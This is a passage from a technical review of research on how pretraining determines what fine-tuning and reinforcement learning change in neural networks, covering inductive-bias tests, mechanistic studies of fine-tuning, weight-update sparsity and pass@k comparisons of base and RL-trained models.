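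Every sentence has one verb in "-ing", so a model must find the main verb to apply the grammatical rule. A model that learned this rule puts the third sentence in the same class as the first, while one that learned to look for "the" puts the fourth sentence there instead. The test sentences also follow different templates from the training sentences, so the model can't succeed by recognising a template.

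The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical rule on the test sentences. It is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. A model that follows the grammatical rule on 75% of the sentences in each class scores 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5.

A score of −1 would not be evidence of a preference if the model couldn't identify main verbs. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned each model on unambiguous data, where only one rule fits, and excluded the features it failed to learn.

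### How much contrary evidence changes the rule

They pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and added the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Most features were learnable after very little pretraining, and only two of the grammatical ones needed 100 million words. But on ambiguous data, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. RoBERTa-base was the only one to follow the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface rule.

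The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training examples with sentences on which the rules disagree, labelled according to the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining | Contrary examples needed before the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch still incomplete at 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Switch already under way with none |

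The preference varied a lot between pairs of features. The models rarely relied on sentence length, even without contrary examples, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case. When the alternative to title case was an irregular past-tense verb, RoBERTa-base needed 10 contrary examples to switch, and the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words changes the kind of text as well as the amount, because RoBERTa-base also trained on news and web pages that were not in the other models' training data. The researchers also considered smaller networks for the smaller datasets, so network size may account for some of the trend.

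The contrary examples always supported grammar, so they show how easily a preference for surface rules can be overturned, but not how easily RoBERTa-base's preference for grammatical rules can be. The unambiguous data provide a partial answer. RoBERTa-base usually ignored "the" when both rules fit, but it learned to classify by "the" when no other rule worked. Its preference for grammatical rules therefore did not stop it from learning a surface rule.

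### How easily a feature can be extracted

A model can represent the main verb and still classify by the word "the". In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature can be predicted from how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. Their results supported this.

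Extractability is how easily a feature can be read from a network's internal activations, as distinct from whether the feature is present at all. *MultiContrievers* (2024) describes one way to measure it, which is to see how far the activations compress a list of labels for the feature. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations. The probe learns from a growing set of examples and predicts the labels of the next batch each time. Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it. A yes-or-no label therefore takes 1 bit if the probe is guessing and 0.15 bits if it gave the right answer 90%. If 1,000 such labels take 250 bits in total instead of 1,000, the compression ratio is 4.

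Probes for two features might both reach 99% accuracy, one after 50 examples and the other after 5,000. The first feature would have a much higher compression ratio, and a model fine-tuned on ambiguous data would be more likely to use it. This could explain why RoBERTa's preference for grammar appeared so long after the grammatical features did, if further pretraining kept making those features easier to extract. Hermann and Lampinen raised a similar hypothesis about image networks. In the diagonal linear network, too, the implicit penalty is lower on features that pretraining already used.

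Extractability also seems to matter under other training methods. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias when reinforcement learning replaces ordinary fine-tuning. But a model can stop using a shortcut that remains easy to extract. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that training models to avoid shortcuts based on shared words or negation made those shortcuts easier to extract from the models' representations.

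*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) predicts how much evidence a network needs before it switches features. A rule's total length is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a more complex rule takes 500 bits and 0.1 bits per example. The simple rule's total is shorter up to 1,000 examples, where both reach 600 bits, and the complex rule's is shorter after that. In the paper's experiments, trained networks switched features at the dataset sizes where the rule with the shortest total changed.

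Pretraining might work by giving the complex rule a shorter description. If it shortened that description from 500 bits to 150, the switch in this example would come at 125 examples instead of 1,000. That would fit the pattern in RoBERTa, but this is only an analogy because nobody measured the description lengths of RoBERTa's rules.

RoBERTa is very small by current standards, and there is still no general way to find out which features a newer model prefers. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) says that describing inductive biases is an open problem and that matching a training method to a dataset is still largely trial and error.

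### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

An ambiguous-training test compares two rules the researcher has chosen. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a broader test, the inductive bias probe, which checks whether a model generalises in line with a whole theory of its subject. Their main example was a transformer with 109 million parameters, pretrained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would move next. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

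In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the state, which determines all future motion. A model that had learned this should treat two inputs alike when their states are alike. To test this, the researchers created 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples whose target was a simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions on new inputs. The copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

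The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force of gravity, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true states, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

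This comparison seems fair even though only the nearest-neighbour method was given the planet's mass. The transformer could not have worked out the mass from the orbit, because a light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on it. But the force experiment included two known force values from each test system, which is enough to fix anything that stays constant in that system. Vafa and colleagues also pretrained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, and the formula they recovered, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

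They found a more specific preference in the board game Othello. Each input is a list of moves, and the state is the board those moves produce. The first two rows of the table give probe scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The other rows give accuracy after training on new tasks that depend only on the board.

| Measure for the transformer | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on Othello |
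|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for the same board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different predictions for different boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which player has more tiles | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Which half of the board has more black tiles | 85.5% | 96.5% |

Pretraining made the transformer worse at telling boards apart in the probe but much better at the new tasks. The model most often confused different boards that allow the same next moves. Its pretraining task, predicting a legal move, did not require it to tell such boards apart. A pretrained model's preferences can therefore conflict with the true theory and still be far more useful than random weights.

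Vafa and colleagues also tried three commercial models that were current in mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put 450 positions from a solar system in the prompt, along with the force at 10 of them. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and didn't change the weights, so it is weak evidence about what the same models would learn from fine-tuning.

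### Design choices and starting weights

The transformer's failure with orbits may come more from its design than from pretraining. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. The vectors for neighbouring positions start out unrelated, so the network has to learn which positions are close together before it can calculate distances or forces. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear fit between those vectors and the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86.

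Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors. The transformer then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also restricted the network to the most recent positions, forces appeared in its internal representations. In Newton's theory, two successive positions are enough to calculate the next one, whereas fitting an ellipse requires a longer stretch of the orbit. The length of the input therefore determined how the network predicted orbits. But researchers may find forces inside a network that it will not use after fine-tuning, as the work on extractability shows.

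Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, tested how far suitable starting weights can make up for the wrong architecture. They used meta-learning, which practises on many small tasks to find a starting point from which a single training step works well:

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

θ is the starting weights, L is the loss on a task's few examples, α holds a separate learning rate for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Meta-learning adjusts both θ and α to lower the loss of θ′ on further examples from the same task.

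In one experiment, networks had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each. Starting from random weights, a transformer reached 12% accuracy and a convolutional network (designed for images) reached 74%. Meta-learning raised these to 90% and 95%, narrowing the gap from 62 points to 5, but an LSTM (an older design for sequences) still reached only 26%.

A second experiment examined a starting point that suits the wrong tasks. The networks had to learn the remainder when a number is divided by a modulus m, from noisy examples covering every whole number from 0 to 99. The table gives the range of squared errors on new moduli across seven combinations of architecture and input format.

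| Moduli in meta-learning, then in the test | Meta-learned start, 1 step | Random start, 1 step | Random start, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, then even (up to 40) | 1.0–2.1 | 12–37 | 4.7–27 |
| 1–20, then 21–40 | 52–113 | 38–51 | 22–49 |

Meta-learning helped greatly when the new moduli lay between familiar ones, but when they lay outside the familiar range, all seven combinations did worse than the same networks starting from random weights. Bencomo and colleagues plot the curves of one LSTM, which still resembled those for the moduli it had been trained on, even though the examples clearly indicated a different function.

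Learned preferences clearly outweighed the evidence here, but only over a single step. More steps from the meta-learned start might have removed the deficit, so the result doesn't show ossification. Unlike ordinary pretraining, meta-learning optimises directly for quick adaptation. It also tuned the learning rates, so the starting weights alone may not explain the benefit or the harm.

### Swapping instruction datasets between models

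Researchers can separate a base language model's influence from that of the fine-tuning data by swapping the data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* for 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias.

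The experiment used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction datasets that other developers had used to fine-tune them, Tulu-2 and Flan. Each model was fine-tuned separately on each dataset, with three random seeds. Models that share a dataset should have similar biases if the biases come from the instructions, while models that share a base should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

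The base model affected the biases more than the instruction data did. Across all 32 biases, models with the same base were on average about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, while models with the same instruction data were only about 4% closer to each other than to models with different data. The base model also mattered more in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned. Both percentages are small, so most of the variation between models came from other sources, including the seed.

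Many of the biases were barely visible before fine-tuning. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, OLMo's score moved from 0.04 to −0.32 after its original instruction tuning, while T5's moved from −0.03 to 0.50. After the swap, most models kept the bias direction typical of their base model. Pretraining had apparently fixed how each model would respond to fine-tuning more than the behaviour itself, and testing the base model's answers would not have revealed that response.

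OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference. It also used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, which may have preserved more of the base model. The Llama and Mistral models are a useful check because their developers fine-tuned all the weights, though not under controlled conditions.

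The weak effect of instruction data may not hold for other datasets or behaviours. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes ordinary-looking fine-tuning datasets that reliably induced behaviours none of their examples stated. Tulu-2 and Flan were also never meant to correct cognitive biases, so they may have contained little evidence against the biases that survived. Researchers could measure how firmly a bias is fixed in a base model with the method of Warstadt and colleagues, adding examples that contradict the bias until it disappears on new questions and counting how many that takes.

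## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

The cognitive-bias experiments suggest that a base model's tendencies can survive fine-tuning, but they don't show whether fine-tuning rewrites the mechanisms behind those tendencies or only adds a wrapper. The clearest evidence on this question comes from networks whose original mechanism researchers already knew.

### Counting letters

Jain and colleagues obtained such networks in two ways. They used Tracr, a tool that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, and they trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main task, they pretrained a network to count certain letters in a string, most often the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter b.

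In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding one. On a string with three a's and seven b's, this shortcut gives 4 instead of 7.

Networks that had rarely counted b's in pretraining tended to learn the shortcut. Jain and colleagues found that when the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons from such a network let it count a's again and made it worse at the new task. A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the network's intermediate layers, so the old ability was intact and those few neurons were the wrapper around it.

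The researchers then trained the fine-tuned networks to count a's again. Networks that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. The shortcut networks took about 3,000 steps, while a control network pretrained to count b's instead of a's took 4,500. That difference is modest, so the evidence for a wrapper in the shortcut networks comes mainly from removing neurons and from the probe.

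Deeper changes required a higher learning rate. In the Tracr networks, attention stayed on the a's unless the rate was high and the data contained no shortcut. In the trained networks, the count of a's became harder to read only at the higher fine-tuning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate, and only if pretraining had included very little counting of b's. The wrapper finding therefore applies to fine-tuning at a low learning rate on a task for which the network already has a useful capability.

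Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned a small story-writing model to avoid plot twists. With one method, the share of its stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a control model pretrained on stories without twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 44% or 56% for the first model, depending on the learning rate, and 31% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

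### The same attention heads after fine-tuning

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, searched ordinary language models for a mechanism that predates fine-tuning. They gave Llama-7B lists of the contents of seven boxes, in the form "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and asked what one box contained. They located the attention heads involved by replacing a head's output with its output on an unrelated list and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell.

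Researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some locate the relevant object in a list, others pass on its position, and a last group fetches the object at that position. To test the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
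|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Circuits of the same size made of random heads scored about zero, so the old circuit survived fine-tuning. It worked better in the two arithmetic models than in Llama, but this improvement accounts for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points those models gained. The rest depended on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the arithmetic models' circuits from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The added heads did the same kinds of work as the old ones.

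In another test, the researchers copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama while both models processed the same text. Llama's accuracy rose to match the fine-tuned model's, so the two models must represent this information in compatible ways.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened and extended an existing mechanism. However, the arithmetic data contained no questions about what was in a box, so training on it put no direct pressure on the model to form a new mechanism for this task. Fine-tuning may make larger changes to the abilities it targets. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied only one task.

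### Comparing whole sets of features

Circuit analysis starts from one chosen task and can miss changes elsewhere. A broader method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), published uses have mostly compared a base model with its fine-tuned version.

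*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which deals with narrow fine-tuning, sorts the features by the ratio

R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

where d_base and d_ft are a feature's two vectors and the bars denote length. If the vectors are equally long, R is 0.5 and both models use the feature. If the fine-tuned model's vector has nearly vanished, R is close to 1, and the feature belongs to the base model alone. A thin wrapper should leave most features near 0.5.

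Narrow fine-tuning may change the activations so little that a crosscoder uses nearly its whole dictionary for what the base and fine-tuned models share. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) therefore compares a crosscoder with a design that subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and builds a dictionary of the differences alone. For SmolLM2-360M, the crosscoder's dictionary has 30,720 features, 32 times the model's 960 activations per token in each layer. Subtraction makes small changes easier to see but discards what stayed the same, so it can't show whether an old mechanism survives. A crosscoder shows which features the models share, but not whether later layers still use them in the same way.

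### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning often moves the weights very little, but even tiny changes can have a large effect. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied such a case in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT2-medium to be less toxic using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred continuations of a text more probable and rejected ones less so.

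First they worked out how the base model produces toxic text. The output of a feedforward layer is a sum over its units,

Σ σ(x · k) v

where x is the layer's input, σ is the activation function, and each unit has a key vector k and a value vector v. The better the input matches a unit's key, the more of its value vector the unit adds. The researchers found 128 value vectors that promoted toxic words. Subtracting just one of them from the model's last layer lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

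DPO lowered the score to 0.208, yet the toxic value vectors barely changed. Each of the model's weight vectors and matrices had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an identical direction. Many small changes throughout the network combined to shift the inputs x, which then matched the toxic units' keys less well. The units stayed in the model but were less active, and Lee and colleagues could restore the toxic behaviour by reactivating them.

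Many small weight changes can together switch off a ReLU unit. Suppose a unit has 1,024 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, weights of magnitude about 0.031, and a weighted sum of 1. If every weight moves by 0.001 in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by 1.024 and the unit's output drops from 1 to 0. Each weight changes by only about 3%, and the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is 0.9995. Small shifts in the inputs, as in GPT2-medium, add up in the same way.

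The size of a weight change is therefore a poor measure of its effect. Even a large change can have no effect, such as moving the weights from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which leaves the coefficient the same. The evidence for surface change in GPT2-medium is that the toxic units remained usable, not the small size of the weight change.

### How many numbers fine-tuning needs

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much freedom fine-tuning needs. They left the pretrained weights θ₀ fixed and trained only a short list of numbers z, which a fixed random projection P spreads over the whole network:

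θ = θ₀ + Pz

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of values that must be trained to do about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Training only 200 values was enough for RoBERTa to reach 90% of its full performance at recognising paraphrases. This is easier than reaching 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning, because a model that always gives the most common answer already scores well above zero. More pretraining lowered the intrinsic dimension, and larger models tended to have a lower one after the same number of pretraining updates.

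This suggests that the network had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining, so fine-tuning only had to select and combine what was there. But the result shows how few adjustable numbers fine-tuning can succeed with, and ordinary fine-tuning may change far more. Adjusting the 200 numbers also changes practically every weight in the network, so a low intrinsic dimension doesn't mean that few weights change.

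### Sparse updates and numerical precision

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compares published models before and after each stage of post-training to count how many weights change. Reinforcement learning or preference training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning on sample answers left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

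How many weights change seems to depend more on the data than on the training method. Fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Text to which the model already assigns high probability requires little change. Penalties for moving away from the original model made almost no difference.

Although these updates are sparse, the average rank of the update matrices was above 99% of the maximum, so the changes affected nearly every direction in which a layer can act. Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models from the same starting points while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The retrained models were at least as accurate as the first fine-tuned versions, and over 90% of their final weights were the same.

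How many weights count as unchanged depends partly on how precisely a computer stores them. Most of these models use BF16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives a typical example. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes. One step at a learning rate of 0.000003 moves it by only about 0.000003, so the change would take about 13 such steps in the same direction.

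The same study found that more than 99.4% of the BF16 weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed the same from one step to the next. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, only 1.27% of the weights that moved in 32-bit precision also changed in BF16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that sparsity was weak in 32-bit weights and increased in coarser formats.

Those figures describe single steps. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where the hidden changes add up until they become visible, so rounding should hide less over a whole run. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by raising the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity mostly disappeared when the weights were stored in 32 bits.

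The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the threshold used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which overlooks real changes to very small weights. With a threshold a thousand times smaller, the unchanged share falls from 96% to 72% in one model and from 81% to 52% in another. Zhu and colleagues used a threshold proportional to each weight and still found that reinforcement learning left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than fine-tuning on sample answers did (0.6% to 19%).

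### Where the updates fall

Zhu and colleagues argue that the base model determines which weights change, and that numerical precision only amplifies this pattern. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Changes were more common among small weights and less common among "principal" weights, which contribute most to a layer's strongest channels.

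Rounding could produce some of this pattern regardless of the shape of the loss. BF16 represents small numbers more finely, so an update of a given size is more likely to change the stored value of a small weight than a large one, and all runs from one base model start with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues also rotated some layers so that the network computed the same function with different individual weights. The overlap in those layers fell to chance level. They treat this as strong evidence that the geometry of the base model steers the updates. But the rotation also changed which weights were small, so the result doesn't rule out rounding.

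In training experiments, updating only the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, produced much the same learning as ordinary training. Updating only the most principal half gave the worst results. Reinforcement learning left the strengths of each layer's main channels almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on sample answers altered them noticeably, even where the two methods produced similar results in mathematics.

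### When fine-tuning distorts old features

Fine-tuning can also change old features more than the new task requires. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary fine-tuning of image classifiers with training only the last layer (the readout), which turns features into answers. They tested both methods on images like the fine-tuning data and on ten sets of images that differed from it. For example, one classifier learned to recognise bears from images of black bears and sloth bears, then had to recognise brown bears and polar bears.

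| What the researchers trained | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy on different images |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Readout first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The problem starts with the new readout, whose weights are usually initialized randomly or to zero. While the readout is still inaccurate, training to reduce its errors also changes the features beneath it, but only in the directions that the fine-tuning examples cover.

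In a simple case, a linear network computes one feature, 3x₁ + 3x₂, from two inputs and multiplies it by a readout v to give the output. The correct output is 20x₁ + 20x₂, so the pretrained feature needs no change and v should be 20/3. If we train only the readout, v reaches 20/3 and the network is right for all inputs, even though x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example.

Now suppose we train everything, starting from a readout of zero. The coefficient of x₂ never moves, because its gradient is always zero. The coefficient of x₁, b, grows together with the readout, v. With very small steps, v² − b² keeps its starting value of −9, and training stops when vb reaches 20, at v = 4 and b = 5. The network now computes 20x₁ + 12x₂. It fits every training example but gives 12 instead of 20 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

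In this example, training the readout first removes the error before the features can change, which leaves nothing to learn when full fine-tuning begins. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning can still improve them, but it starts from a much smaller error.

The experiments support the remedy, training the readout first, more firmly than the details of the mechanism. Stopping early did not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the different images to choose the stopping point, ordinary fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training only the readout. In the task with the bears, training the readout first made the features move less than a tenth as far as they did in ordinary fine-tuning. But ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of similar images only about 13% further than those of different ones, whereas in the linear example one direction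 doesn't move at all.

Ordinary fine-tuning also did better on two of the ten datasets, where the test images closely resembled the training images. It can do better when the pretrained features are poor, because keeping old features helps only if they suit the new inputs.

These results are compatible with the wrapper finding. Jain and colleagues used low learning rates and networks that could already do something close to the new task, while the image classifiers had to learn a readout from scratch. Post-training usually keeps a language model's existing readout, so this source of distortion should matter less there, although high learning rates can still shift the model's features. The image classifiers' original features may also survive fine-tuning even if accuracy on different images falls. The retraining test that Jain and colleagues used on the counting networks could show whether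 those features return quickly.

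## Reinforcement learning and the base model's abilities

Reinforcement learning tends to change fewer weights than fine-tuning on sample answers, yet it can greatly improve a language model's scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If it only makes the model more reliable, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

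### Learning from checked answers

A computer can often check an answer in mathematics or programming, and this check can serve as the training signal. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward R of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more probable, without anyone having to supply a worked solution.

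A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each solution with the others in its group. How strongly training pushes a solution's probability up or down depends on its advantage:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If one solution out of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong solution's is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every R equals μ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

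Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model sometimes produces. A solution that the model finds in 1% of attempts appears in about 8% of groups of eight attempts. One that it finds once in a million attempts appears in about one group in 125,000, so in practice training never rewards it. Fine-tuning on sample answers, by contrast, raises the probability of those answers even if the model would never have written them.

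### Pass@k

To find out what a model sometimes produces, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct, is about 63%. Researchers don't know the chance of success on each attempt, so they estimate pass@k by making n attempts, counting the correct ones and calculating how often k attempts drawn from those n would include a correct one. If one of four attempts is correct, the estimate for pass@2 is 50%. Researchers then average the estimates over all the problems in a benchmark.

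That average can rise for small k and fall for large k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B, and reinforcement learning makes the model much better at A but unable to solve B.

| Model | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

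The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at nine.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost everything they tested. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using six benchmarks that ranged from school to competition problems. They also tested programming and questions about images, but the starting models for those tests had already been fine-tuned on instructions.

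Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems (the share solved in one attempt) rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the trained model solved almost no problems that its base model couldn't.

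Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. As further evidence, they found that the base model had low perplexity on solutions written by the trained model, as it does on text it tends to write itself. They tested only two problems, and because perplexity averages over tokens, it can hide a rare step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of 0.1%, that token raises the perplexity by only 0.7%, although the base model would choose it only once in a thousand attempts.

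*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by examining individual tokens. It reports that reinforcement learning improves a few uncertain token choices by reranking tokens to which the base model already gives high probability. A method that adjusts only such choices, using the base model's own attempts, matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks with much less compute.

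Yue and colleagues tested distillation, which is fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed its base model at every k they tested. At least for this model, the starting weights could therefore support more than reinforcement learning had drawn out of them. Reinforcement learning was limited by exploration, since the model has to produce a good solution by chance before it can learn from it.

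### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k may overstate what a base model can do, because incorrect reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using another language model to judge the reasoning. The trained model did better at every number of attempts allowed per problem, up to 1,024. The result depends on the judge, which Wen and colleagues checked by hand. A judge that rejected valid but untidy reasoning would penalise the base model more than the trained one.

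They also explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and incorrect reasoning does so with probability β, and the model currently reasons correctly with probability c. In a large group, the expected advantage of a correctly reasoned solution is

(1 − c)(α − β) / σ

This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so training favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. But if c is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. The theorem is therefore compatible with the claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent.

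Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing. They took the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved and read the solutions that reached the right answer. For 24 of the problems, at least one of these solutions had valid reasoning. The same was true for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing probably inflates base models' scores on some mathematics benchmarks, but it can't explain all the crossings.

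### Token limits and sampling error

Some published crossings may also be chance results from too little data. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) retested nine public models trained by reinforcement learning, including four used by Yue and colleagues. A crossing counted only if there was statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. With the usual limits on solution length, only one model met this standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing so many models. The other crossings may still be real, but there were too few data to establish them.

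The length limit affects the result because base models tend to write longer solutions, and a solution cut off before its answer counts as wrong. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 problems under three length limits.

| Limit in tokens | Base model's solutions cut off | DeepScaleR's solutions cut off | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
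| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, but not statistically supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Statistically supported |

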